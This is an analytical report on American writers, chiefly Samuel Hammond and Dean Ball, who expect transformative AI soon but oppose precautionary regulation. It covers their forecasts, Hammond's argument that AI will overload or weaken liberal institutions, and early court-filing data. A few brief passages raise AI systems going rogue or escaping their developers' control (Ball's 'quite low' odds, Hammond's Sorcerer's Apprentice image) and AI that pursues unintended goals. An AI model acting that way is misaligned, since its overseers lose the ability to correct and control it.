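# AGI-aware conservatism: expecting transformative AI while opposing precautionary regulation

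## The writers, their premises and the terms of the debate

AGI-aware conservatism is a position in American technology policy which holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near, but that precautionary regulation of it is still a mistake. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Precautionary regulation means rules that restrict or license a technology before anyone has shown that it causes harm, because the harm might be severe. The label is descriptive. The writers who hold the position do not use it as a name for their group, and they disagree on several important points. Most of them work, or have worked, at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington.

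People who expect AI to remake the economy and the state usually want governments to restrain it, while people who oppose regulation tend to expect something closer to an ordinary technology. In September 2025 the interviewer Robert Wiblin asked Dean Ball, one of the two main writers who combine high expectations of AI with opposition to regulation, about this unusual pairing. Ball thought superintelligence very likely within twenty years, took AI-assisted bioweapons seriously and worried about AI companies worth $50 trillion. Wiblin remarked that anyone hearing this might expect Ball to push for regulation, yet he had become one of its most prominent sceptics. Ball answered that the wrong rules, adopted too early, could lock society into a bad arrangement and help produce the future they were meant to prevent.

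### The writers

Samuel Hammond, an economist, leads AI work at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). His earlier jobs include work on regional development for the Canadian government and on social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, according to FAI's *Samuel Hammond* (2026). His most compact statement on the subject is "Ninety-five Theses on AI" (2024), a list of short numbered assertions grouped under headings. In two of the headings, he argues that most proposed AI regulation is ill-conceived or premature and that people who dismiss the risks of AGI as science fiction suffer from a failure of imagination. In the opening theses, he calls for the government to monitor frontier models closely. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one.

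The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries far more than Hammond about AI catastrophe, went through Hammond's list in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* and agreed with much of it. Hammond had written that the best response to AI probably combines targeted regulation with deregulation across most of the economy. Mowshowitz joked that the same would be true if there were no AI. Much of the deregulation Hammond proposes would indeed appeal to a free-market economist who expected nothing from AI.

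Dean Ball came to AI from conservative and free-market institutes, including the Manhattan Institute, the Hoover Institution and the Mercatus Center. He writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, which he founded to make an informed case for techno-optimism. In 2025 he spent five months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where, according to his *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for AI. He then became a senior fellow at FAI.

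In the summer of 2026 Ball joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures, while remaining a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that frontier developers had become a new centre of political and economic power, and that he no longer thought he could understand them from outside. His team is separate from OpenAI's lobbying staff, and he keeps the right to publish his own views. The job explains little about his main positions, which he had published before he announced the move. Readers may still weigh it when judging his later writing, since the rules he writes about would bind his employer.

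FAI was formerly called Lincoln Network, and it announced Hammond's hiring under that name in *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*. It launched its AI programme in April 2023.

A younger group now does much of the programme's research. Drayson described their subjects in mid-2026 in *Updates from the AI Team*. Daniel King works on data centres and the government's preparedness for frontier AI. Blaine Dillingham writes about surveillance and concentrated power, and argued against a pause in a public debate in Chicago. Vinny Pimpale asks how recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would affect nuclear deterrence. Emerson Alden and Amelia Michael study industrial robots. The group shares a newsletter, Policy Gradients, which is named after a family of machine-learning methods and written for both AI developers and policymakers.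 FAI also runs an eight-week fellowship that teaches conservative policy staff in Washington about AI.

### What they expect, and when

Ball has given the clearest numbers. In the September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He expected a general form of it, meaning systems robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains, in five to ten years, perhaps a little longer. For systems that beat the best humans, he gave one to ten years, depending on the field. He doubted that such a system could take over the physical world overnight, because machinery wears out and gets replaced slowly. Some American nuclear submarines, for example, will not retire until the 2050s. By mid-2026 he thought AI's dangerous hacking abilities had arrived roughly on schedule. Robotics had surprised him, and he had cut his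 estimate for dexterous robot hands to about eight months.

Hammond prefers to describe the change rather than predict when it will come. In *The Narrow Path*, a mid-2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he called AGI "quite near" and predicted an institutional upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but in much less time. In February 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, he named software development, investment banking, management and law as the first kinds of work that AI would take over. By November he was writing that frontier models could make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars, so the short end of Ball's range was about right, at least in mathematics.

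In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, published on 2 November 2026, Hammond renamed FAI's AI Policy programme Super Intelligence Policy. He argued that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from spam filters to chess engines, and that lawmakers need a word for the systems that matter. He defined Super Intelligence as highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions" and may soon surpass humans in every cognitive domain. He wrote that today's frontier models already qualify by any commonsense definition, because they work in large teams for weeks, operate other software, find security flaws that people had missed for decades and contribute new results to science.

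The usual meaning is stricter. Superintelligence normally refers to AI that surpasses humans in nearly every cognitive domain, a sense that owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hammond's definition requires only several domains, and it keeps out chess engines by demanding persistence and goals instead of breadth. On his terms the claim about current models is reasonable. It does not show that Ball's forecast has come true, because Ball was forecasting superiority across the board. (Ball has a looser use of his own. He calls AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a "narrow" superintelligence.)

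The change of vocabulary also affects how Hammond's older work reads. In a 2024 heading he wrote that the AI wave was inevitable but superintelligence was not, and he called the creation of a superintelligence inherently dangerous, however easy or hard it might be to control. He meant a single unified system far above human ability, and in the announcement he still reserves the phrase "true Super Intelligence" for something that lies ahead. Applying the 2026 definition to the 2024 text would wrongly suggest that he now runs a programme devoted to something he once hoped to avoid. Elsewhere, this report uses "superintelligence" in its strict sense unless it appears as FAI's own term.

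### Four shared premises

Hammond and Ball reach their conclusions by different routes, but both rely on the following steps.

1. AI will soon be transformative. Hammond compares the coming change with industrialisation. Ball also looks back to the rise of farming, which he thinks probably left people shorter and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, so neither of them takes a good result for granted.

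2. Institutions are the weak point. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023) Hammond complained that people in AI safety study what AI will do directly and neglect its indirect effects on institutions. Ball worries that AI will upset the balance between capital and labour on which, in his view, the modern nation-state depends.

3. Officials cannot yet write good rules for it. Hammond's theses warn against comprehensive statutes while the basic categories of the technology are still shifting. Ball said in 2025 that nobody knew whether AI companies would end up like utilities or like Standard Oil, and that early regulation creates path dependency, in which a first choice narrows all the later ones.

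4. Some state functions must grow stronger all the same. Both writers want more state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, at least in security and in the state's own use of AI.

The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the easiest to dispute, because ignorance about a dangerous technology can also be a reason to go slowly. Mowshowitz accepted the warning about premature statutes as a general principle but added that lawmakers could not wait long, because events would move fast and government slowly. The fourth step is in tension with the third, since it requires a government that knows too little to regulate AI to know enough to oversee it. Hammond dealt with this in 2024 by asking only for safety tests and disclosures from the few companies whose training runs cost $100 million or more.

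### Where Ball and Hammond part

Ball set out his politics in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a May 2026 essay. He is a libertarian, or "classical liberal", on most policy questions and a conservative in what he loves, and he regards the tension between the two as permanent. He sees the state as a "tragic necessity". He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules against algorithmic discrimination and rules on algorithmic pricing or design, as well as pauses and bans on development. He doubts that AI will end humanity.

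Ball makes one exception, for catastrophic risks, by which he means extreme damage that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. He supports regulation against these risks for four reasons. Such events are terrible in themselves. Defending against them is part of the state's job. Markets handle them badly. If a model from Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion, helped an attacker do $5 trillion of damage, the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. His last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that national security agencies will certainly take an interest in models that can serve as weapons, and he fears that they will then try to keep the best AI for themselves. He would rather define the state's role early and place private institutions between the government and the developers, so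 that regulation limits the government as well as the companies.

Hammond began as what he calls a hardcore libertarian and gave that up after reading history. He said in the 2025 interview that property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom are recent constructions, and that in some cases they grew out of stronger states. His approach belongs to institutional economics, which explains firms, courts and agencies partly by transaction costs, the costs of finding and bargaining with others, monitoring them and enforcing agreements. When technology changes those costs, institutions that suited the old ones may stop working. He borrows from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the "narrow corridor", the balance between a strong state and a strong society in which liberty survives. Hammond worries about a weak state about as much as an overbearing one, while Ball worries more about an overbearing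 one.

Hammond and Ball favor different policies. Hammond said in 2025 that he would like to impose more rigorous oversight on AI laboratories and, at the same time, declare a "jubilee" on existing regulation in most other sectors. He also expects some increase in surveillance to become unavoidable as dangerous capabilities spread. In 2024 he defended computing-power thresholds as a temporary way to identify the companies that need oversight. Ball thinks such thresholds will become less useful over time, and he would instead select companies by their spending on research and development.

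Ball and Hammond have also diverged on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In 2025, Ball called the odds of a model going rogue "quite low". Hammond was also fairly relaxed about control that year, but in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) he compared the state of the field to Goethe's apprentice, who enchants a broom and cannot make it stop.

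### Kinds of rule, and the neighbouring camps

Ball's positions on two California bills show which rules he will accept. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards. The governor vetoed it. In 2025, after a new generation of "reasoning models" had impressed him, Ball supported its successor, SB 53. That law rests on a transparency duty, which legally requires developers to publish safety policies, test results or incidents but does not prescribe which safeguards to use. Independent verification goes further by having an expert third party check that a company follows its published safety policy. It is one form of private governance, in which private bodies run standards, audits or insurance under public oversight.

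Another dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Hammond said that its supporters had misjudged the obstacle, because old laws on medicine, finance and education would slow AI's spread more than new laws about AI would.

Libertarians and free-market writers also dislike regulation, but many expect less from AI or expect it later. Ball charges that libertarians have mostly dealt with catastrophic risk by denying it, which he thinks gains them a little time at best. That description does not fit the free-market writer Pethokoukis (2026), who in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* accepts the evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development but stresses the bottlenecks that remain.

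Populist and religious conservatives distrust the AI companies and often their goal as well. Hammond recalls that Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, told an FAI gala that he welcomed the prospect of 10 per cent annual growth but, as a Christian, did not want to become post-human. *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, a reply to Ball in the magazine Compact, treats the tension between conservatism and any plan to build superintelligence as obvious. Ball predicted in 2025 that the movement to pause AI might find its natural home on the populist right.

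AI safety advocates accept the first premise but usually draw the opposite conclusion from it. The Future of Life Institute wants a moratorium on superintelligence until it has broad scientific consensus and public support, and the physicist Max Tegmark debated the question with Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Others would accept a delay. In "AI 2040: Plan A", a 2026 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent learning to control it.

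## The argument that AI will make existing institutions obsolete

The weakness of institutions is the premise Hammond has worked out most fully of those he shares with Ball. He did so in "AI and Leviathan", three essays from August and September 2023. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to stop its subjects from attacking one another.) Hammond argues that AI could break up the institutions of liberal democracy even if every AI system does exactly what its user wants. He also expects this damage to come before anyone builds a superintelligence, so governments would already be weakened when they faced the more dangerous technology.

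The first essay, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 23 August, begins with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People might get used to nudity, or line their homes and underwear with lead, or the government might ban the glasses and build an inspectorate to find them. Hammond thinks people could not just agree to leave the glasses unused, because each person gains from wearing a pair whatever the others do. He thinks AI is barely different. Machine-learning systems can already identify people by their walk and work out what someone typed from the sound of the keys, so a society that relied on such things staying hidden has to adapt.

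### Transaction costs and the size of the state

Hammond explains why institutions have the shape they do by drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist if markets work so well. Coase answered that using a market has transaction costs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, a 2023 interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, Hammond gives the example of a company that cannot tell what a contractor does all day, and so may find it cheaper to hire an employee and supervise the work.

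In the second essay he extends this reasoning to governments. A private road builder would have to make a deal with every landowner along the route, and any of them could hold out for more money, so the state usually builds motorways. Neighbours could in principle trade rights to pollute the air, but a pollution tax is far easier to arrange. The division of labour between the state and private organisations can differ from country to country. Private associations run many of Sweden's roads, and most rich countries guarantee health insurance without owning the hospitals.

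Hammond expects AI to change these costs a great deal, which should also change which tasks suit a state. A software agent that works around the clock and never steals removes much of the principal-agent problem, the risk that people hired to do a job will serve themselves instead. A model that can watch video makes supervision cheap. With Justin Bullock and Seb Krier, Hammond later added that AI agents could negotiate for their owners and settle conflicts that governments now handle with all-or-nothing rules. For example, two neighbours' agents might agree on a price for a noisy party, where today a town sets a curfew.

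Coase's theory does not settle whether AI will move work into organisations or out of them. An organisation keeps a task in-house when doing and supervising it there costs less than the outside price plus the cost of finding, bargaining with and checking on a supplier. AI lowers the cost of both supervision and dealing with suppliers. Work moves out to markets and contracts if the cost of dealing with suppliers falls more. If supervision costs fall more, hierarchies grow, including the state, which is the largest. Hammond more or less concedes this in the second essay, where he writes that AI could let regulators micromanage things they could never see before, or could shrink their offices because compliance becomes automatic. He therefore needs further premises to predict that governments will lose ground.

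### Why liberal governments in particular

Companies will adopt AI faster than governments, Hammond argues, and constitutions will stop liberal governments from using it as freely.

He does not think slow adoption is inevitable. He told Docker that much of a bureaucracy's work is passing documents along with a little judgment added, which language models do well, and that Microsoft already supplies the government's office software. He worries that government jobs and procedures may not adapt. When AI can write a monthly statistical report, a company gives the analyst other work, while a government post tends to stay the same.

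Hammond's constitutional example is an almost perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment lets a defendant refuse to face one. The law also bars employers from using polygraphs on their staff, but that ban becomes hard to enforce once a hidden recording of someone's face is enough to detect a lie. The most intrusive monitoring would therefore shift towards private bodies. Hammond thinks this has happened before. Americans put up with rules from casinos, homeowners' associations and comedy clubs (some of which confiscate phones at the door) that they would find tyrannical from a government.

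Fear adds to the demand for such places. Hammond writes that few people will misuse AI, but that a small number can bring restrictions on everyone, as nineteen hijackers did for air travel in 2001. He expects more shared spaces to work like airports, which search everyone who chooses to enter. In the third essay, he argues that private organisations may do this better than public ones because they owe their customers fewer rights, competition and contracts make them easier to trust, and they can exclude people.

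Hammond therefore concludes that AI will bring a "net weakening" of liberal governments relative to the rest of society. This claim is narrower than the word "obsolete" suggests, since a government could grow in absolute terms and still lose ground to companies. It also excludes China, whose government he expects AI to strengthen. He also warns that a government that realises AI threatens its sovereignty will be tempted into a totalitarian crackdown.

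Docker asked whether private rule was so worrying, given that a customer who dislikes Walmart can go to Target. Hammond agreed that choice is the best defence of the liberal arrangement, and said a low Uber rating is tolerable so long as it does not follow the rider into every other part of life. But he added that surveillance which people build for themselves, one doorbell camera at a time, might be harder to resist than the official kind, since nobody can change the rules. He also thinks AI could sort people in neighbourhoods and workplaces, much as insurers stop pooling safe and risky customers once they can tell them apart. The freedom to leave would then least protect people with bad records, who might have hardly any private providers to choose from, while people with perfect records would have plenty.

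### Printing presses and railways

Hammond's "null hypothesis" is that widespread access to powerful AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. Researchers keep a null hypothesis until the evidence rules it out, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects continuity. He illustrates the effects of printing with the English Civil War. The press was two centuries old by then, but output was only just taking off. Readers met dissenting opinions, found others who shared them and organised against the Church. When censorship broke down in the 1640s, radicals found one another even faster, and within a few years the conflict led to mass violence and the execution of the king.

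The comparison supports less than it seems to, because two hundred years between the invention and the war leave room for many other causes, and Hammond himself calls the proximate ones complex. The outcome is a bigger problem for his argument, because in his own account the turmoil of the printing era pushed Europe's scattered kingdoms and principalities to consolidate into nation-states with standing armies and professional tax collectors. Printing may show that an information technology can help bring down a government, but it gives no reason to think that such a technology makes governments unnecessary.

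Hammond's best evidence that monitoring costs matter comes from the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. He cited their working paper, *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, which used the spread of both railways and telegraphs across the United States. The final version (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026) uses railways. They collected personnel records of federal employees from 1817 to 1905 and calculated the travel time between Washington and each county in each decade. Railways also bring trade, which might attract federal offices for reasons unrelated to supervision. They therefore compared counties that had gained similar amounts of track and access to markets, but whose travel times to Washington had fallen by different amounts.

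Counties were more likely to get a federal presence when travel to Washington became faster. Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that without the faster journeys, the share of counties with a federal presence would have been 14.5 percentage points lower by 1900, a reduction of about a quarter. Faster journeys to other large cities made no difference. The effect of faster journeys to Washington was strongest in jobs that are hard to supervise, and tax collection accounted for much of it. Staff in the better-connected offices were also less likely to share a surname, a sign that the federal government no longer had to rely on family ties to keep its officials loyal. Mastrorocco and Teso acknowledge that easier communication may explain part of the growth, since officials in distant offices could now send hard problems to headquarters.

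Easier monitoring made this liberal state bigger, which is the reverse of what Hammond predicts for liberal states now. The two are compatible because railways helped Washington monitor its own officials, while AI will help companies, criminals and private citizens as well as the state. Companies also gained from faster travel, and Mastrorocco and Teso cite research in which firms invested more in a plant when the journey from headquarters got shorter. The balance therefore depends on who adopts AI sooner and what each is allowed to do with it, which the history of nineteenth-century railways cannot settle. That history does show a weakness in the constitutional premise, though. The Bill of Rights restricts how a government may watch its citizens, but it puts far fewer limits on how a government checks its own records. Hammond told Docker that an "Inspector General GPT" could find corruption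 across the civil service. A liberal government that built one would be using AI as Washington used the railways, to monitor its own officials.

### Taxis in New York

Hammond's favourite example of an institution being displaced is the taxi commission. He made this case before the current AI boom, in work that the Adam Smith Institute's *Uber forms of governance* summarises. Uber checks drivers through ratings, sets fares by algorithm and decides who may work, so it acts as a kind of private licensing authority. It can experiment more freely than a public regulator, and it has to avoid abusing its position because a competitor may enter the market. In "AI and Leviathan", Hammond writes that taxis in markets like New York went from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years.

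The city's own counts confirm the direction of the change but not its size. Dey, Tirtha and colleagues (2022) report that daily taxi trips fell from 450,000 in 2015 to 285,000 in 2018, while trips through the apps rose from 60,000 to 700,000. Taxis' share of the combined total fell from about 88 per cent to about 29 per cent. By 2019 the apps had 74 per cent of for-hire trips, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*, which leaves taxis with roughly a quarter. Taxis still lost most of their share, but the market nearly doubled between 2015 and 2018 while taxi trips fell by a little more than a third, so much of the apps' business was new.

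Hammond's larger claim, that control of the market passed from a public commission to competing platforms, needs more correction than the figure does. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* (2018) shows that Uber, Lyft, Via and Juno all operate under licences from the commission. In 2018 the city also limited the number of for-hire vehicles in Manhattan because the apps had worsened congestion there. The platforms took over the daily work of matching riders with drivers and removing bad drivers, but the commission still controlled who could enter a market that was now about twice as large.

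Ride-hailing may also be an unusually easy case. The Oxford Internet Institute contrasts it with Homejoy, a platform for hiring cleaners. Once a household had found a cleaner it liked, the two could deal with each other directly and no longer needed the platform to police the work. Taxi passengers still need it because each driver is a stranger. They can also judge a ride as soon as it ends. Drugs are harder to judge, which is a problem for Hammond's suggestion, in the 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, that there might one day be an "Uber" for drug approvals. A patient who has a heart attack two years after starting a new medicine cannot tell whether the medicine caused it, and other patients' reviews will not help. Someone has to run a trial or find a substitute for one. Hammond hopes that computer models of the human body will eventually provide that substitute, but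 this would be a scientific advance and would owe little to lower transaction costs.

### The corridor and its two exits

Unlike anarchists and many libertarians, Hammond denies that a weaker state means a freer society. He contrasts Switzerland, which is decentralised, orderly and free, with Afghanistan, where a weak state allowed the Taliban to supply their own order. Switzerland is inside the narrow corridor between despotism and disorder.

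In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) give the longest account of how AI affects the corridor. They call the two ways out of it the "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control everyone, and the "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to people and groups with better AI than its own. They also trace the effects at three levels of government.

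Governments would have to decide how much judgment individual officials should hand over to AGI. Earlier research advised them to let software decide alone only in simple, repetitive cases. AGI could handle difficult cases too, which would remove the practical reason for that limit, and Bullock and colleagues think it could make some decisions fairer. The American tax authority audits many poor families who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its crude software to check. A better system could also check the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish software, and if many agencies rely on the same model, they will all make the same mistake at once.

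Bullock and colleagues expect agencies to shift towards "system-level" bureaucracies, in which central software makes the decisions and few or no officials meet the public. Such an agency is fast and consistent. It also puts control in very few hands, because an order that once needed the cooperation of thousands of clerks might need only a change to the software. They consider this concentration of control incompatible with a free society unless someone deliberately builds in ways for others to intervene.

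Democratic input is the third level. Researchers have begun testing language models that predict how a given person would vote. Bullock and colleagues imagine accurate "digital twins" that speak for citizens on questions they have no time to study, while elected representatives mostly oversee the system. That could give officials far more information about what people want. But anyone who tampered with the twins could fake public consent, and citizens might lose something by no longer taking part themselves.

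The absent Leviathan is mainly a problem of measurement, because governments can tax and regulate only what they can measure. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term legibility for how easily a state can measure its society. AI helps the state measure more, but it also helps everyone else hide what they do through complex financial structures, false identities or the volume of activity by billions of software agents. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race" and do not predict who will win. The paper's claim is more cautious than those in Hammond's essays. In 2023 he forecast a net weakening of liberal states, but in 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that the state would weaken if AI spread faster outside government than inside it.

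The conditional version is easier to defend, partly because AI could have such a strong opposite effect. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest both more likely and more expensive to suppress. If machines do the work, strikes lose much of their force. Forethought's podcast episode *Liberalism Forever* discusses a related danger. Autocrats have always needed some human supporters to run the offices and command the troops, and loyal AI officials and soldiers would remove that need.

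*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that people who see only a slim path to a good future underestimate how well liberal societies have avoided similar crises that were predicted in the past. The paper is responding to the literature on humanity's long-term future, but its objection also applies to Hammond's narrow corridor. Hammond and his co-authors have a partial answer. They write that liberal states survived industrialisation by adopting social insurance and formal collective bargaining, which changed what those states were. On that reading, the record shows that liberal democracy can adapt, but it gives little assurance that today's courts and agencies will last or that they will adapt as fast as AI requires.

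### An overloaded agency, worked through

Hammond's third essay describes regulators and courts that cannot keep up with the volume of activity AI makes possible. Suppose, for example, that a consumer agency can decide 600 complaints a year. Preparing a complaint costs $1,000, mostly in lawyers' fees, and at that price 500 people a year file one, so the agency keeps up. Then AI cuts the cost to $10, and complaints rise to 20,000 a year. The agency can still decide only 600, so its backlog grows each year by 19,400 complaints, or about 32 years of work.

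Nobody in the example has lied or broken a rule, and many of the new complaints may be good ones that people could not afford to bring before. Hammond compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops responding. He told the Center for Humane Technology that legitimate use on a large enough scale would have the same effect, and he returned to the idea in *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?* (2026), an interview with the research organisation Forethought. The old $1,000 cost had rationed the agency's time, although no one designed it to. Without that cost, the backlog would probably grow until people expected to wait for decades and did not bother to file, but by then the agency would be little use to anyone.

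The agency could automate its decisions. To hold the backlog steady, software would have to dispose of 19,400 of the 20,000 complaints, or 97 per cent, without taking up any of an official's time. At 95 per cent, 1,000 complaints a year would still reach officials who can decide 600. Even at 97 per cent, if people appealed one in twenty of the automated decisions to a human, the appeals alone would add 970 cases. The agency could prevent this by refusing appeals, but then a central system would be making nearly all its decisions with nobody to review them, which is a step towards the despotic side of the corridor.

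The other option is private arbitration. Suppose a firm offers an AI arbitrator that reads all the evidence and rules the same afternoon for $50, much as Hammond imagines in the third essay. If 19,400 of the disputes go there, the agency can manage the rest. But a company that expects to lose has no reason to agree to this unless a contract already requires it to, and one that loses may refuse to pay. If that happened in one case in twenty, 970 winners a year would need a court to enforce the award. The courts would still have less work, because enforcing an award is easier than deciding a dispute from scratch, but the prospect of court enforcement would remain the reason most losers pay.

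Hammond would probably reply first that platforms can enforce their rules by excluding people. Uber, for example, closes a bad passenger's account instead of suing. The Oxford Internet Institute makes the same point about reputation systems, which give people a cheaper alternative to enforcing a contract in court. Exclusion works when the platform controls something the losing party wants to keep, such as access to customers. It works poorly against someone who is leaving the market anyway, and it doesn't work against someone who is armed.

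Hammond himself raises the objection that private order is vulnerable to force. In the second essay, he writes that he gave up his teenage anarchism when he saw that small opt-in jurisdictions would be conquered or would merge for protection until they had rebuilt the state. He thought this would hold "absent dramatic technological change", and he now thinks AI may be such a change, making a "high-tech anarchy" suddenly viable. But easier bargaining and better reputations do not stop an army, and Hammond does not present private order as safe. At most, he suggests that wealthy enclaves could buy their own defences, and in his scenario strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

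### Useless, outcompeted or overloaded

Hammond uses "obsolete" and related words for several different outcomes. Some government functions might no longer be needed. He asks what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would be for if cars drove themselves and nobody died on the roads. A better service might replace others, as when shoppers trust a private rating that AI updates constantly over a government inspector who visits a farm every few years. Courts, tax audits and drug approvals instead fail in his scenario because people want far more of them than the government can supply.

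The right remedy depends on the problem. A government can end a function that has no work left. If a private service has displaced a function, it may be worth handing over, provided someone still checks the provider, as New York's taxi commission does. An overloaded court needs more capacity, and abolishing it as useless would remove it just when demand was highest. Most of Hammond's strongest examples are cases of overload, so they support a weaker claim than his title, which calls the American future "techno-feudalist". They show that governments that do not change will fail at tasks people still need done.

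Even the case for closing the road safety agency is doubtful, because automation has given it something new to regulate. Bullock and colleagues mention that in 2022 the agency had Tesla recall its self-driving software for rolling through stop signs, which the software had learned to do from human drivers. Hammond seemed to allow for this in 2025, when he wondered whether the agency would wither away or "metastasize into some other beast", and predicted that deciding which parts of government are truly obsolete would be one of the biggest fights.

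## What has happened to institutions since the 2023 forecasts

Hammond put dates on his argument in the third essay of "AI and Leviathan", which the Foundation for American Innovation published in September 2023. The essay covers the coming decades, mostly in four-year periods. Hammond called it informed speculation for scenario planning and assumed that the American government would change little or not at all. That assumption makes the forecast harder to test, because if a court reforms itself and then copes, Hammond can say his forecast assumed no reform.

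Much of his argument depends on the overload of courts and agencies, which he does not expect until 2032 to 2035. The table lists his main predictions and the status of each as of December 2026.

| Prediction | Hammond's dates | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The vast majority of online content is synthetic | 2024–2027 | Right direction, majority not shown |
| Companies automate paperwork and compliance, then downsize | 2024–2027 | Use of AI on time, downsizing open until the end of 2027 |
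| Weakly agentic AIs spread as malware | 2024–2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| AI can match humans on most tasks | By 2029 | On time or early |
| Job losses in cognitive work ramp up | 2028–2031 | Not yet testable |
| The gap between open and closed models widens | 2028–2031 | Not yet testable |
| Lawsuits and economic activity overwhelm courts and agencies | 2032–2035 | Early signs, no breakdown |
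| Tax revenue falls and disputes move to private arbitration | 2032–2035 | Not yet testable |

### Technology and office work

The forecast of human-level AI has held up best. Hammond took it from the research group Epoch AI, whose model suggested that by 2029 developers could use sheer computing power to build a system indistinguishable from humans on most tasks. The scientific and security results he cited in November 2026 suggest the forecast is on time or early, although he chose the examples. Other parts of his timetable now look slow. He expected the first big training run for a superintelligence around 2045, whereas Ball said in 2025 that he expected superintelligence in five to ten years.

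Hammond's warning depends on institutions weakening before superintelligence arrives. If institutions decline no faster than he expected and superintelligence arrives ten years sooner, governments will be stronger when it arrives than he feared, but they will have had less time to prepare.

Hammond's forecast about synthetic content is hard to check because nobody can reliably count AI text across the internet. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reviews studies of smaller collections. In one, researchers estimated that language models had substantially altered 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. In another, researchers ran several detectors over more than 40,000 news articles and found a substantial rise in AI text, especially at local and college outlets. Both results fit the trend Hammond described, but neither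 comes close to establishing the "vast majority" he forecast.

Law is one example of how office work is changing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Hammond was right that language models would fit easily into existing jobs. But we can't tell from wide use whether firms need fewer people, and he expected the larger job losses in 2028 or later. Even those losses would be relevant to his claim about institutions only indirectly, for example if governments collected less tax on wages while more people claimed benefits.

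### More lawsuits without lawyers

In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking submissions because AI-written stories had pushed the number to five times its usual level. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses the episode to explain why courts are more exposed. A magazine can close its inbox or hire editors, but federal courts cannot refuse to hear cases wholesale, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

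Shah and Levy studied about 4.6 million federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' petitions and organised mass litigation. From 2005 to 2022, an average of 23,210 cases a year involved someone without a lawyer. The number reached 31,478 in the 2024 fiscal year and 41,490 in 2025, 79 per cent above the old average. Their share of all cases rose to 16.8 per cent, after staying at about 11 per cent for two decades. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

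This is a large change for a court system but tiny compared with the fortyfold rise in the overloaded agency example. One likely reason is that AI has made only part of a lawsuit cheap. A plaintiff must still pay a $405 federal filing fee and answer the other side's motions.

The courts have not slowed down. The share of self-represented cases that finish within 180 days is about what it was before the pandemic, and Shah and Levy found much the same at 90 and 365 days. But each case now makes more work. They counted docket entries, the court's record of every motion, response, order and hearing, and found that the average self-represented case produced 23.3 of them in its first 180 days by the spring of 2025, up from 16.9 before AI. With more cases as well, the total per court was 158 per cent higher. (That figure describes activity inside cases. It does not mean that the number of lawsuits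 rose by 158 per cent.)

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in the share of self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent. Both studies use the same federal database, so their agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic and adds little independent evidence. Cohen-Sasson also compared the complaints themselves, and the comparison suggests that AI has helped people get into court but not win. Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law and came more often from first-time filers, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, against 53.6 per cent of the others.

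### Is AI the cause?

Neither study proves that AI caused the increase, because every American got access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no group without access to compare with. Shah and Levy instead base their argument on where the increase occurred. It is steep in civil rights and consumer credit cases, where writing a clear complaint is much of the work, and almost absent in patent cases, which need long expert argument. In all but six states, the 2025 count was also higher than in any single year before AI.

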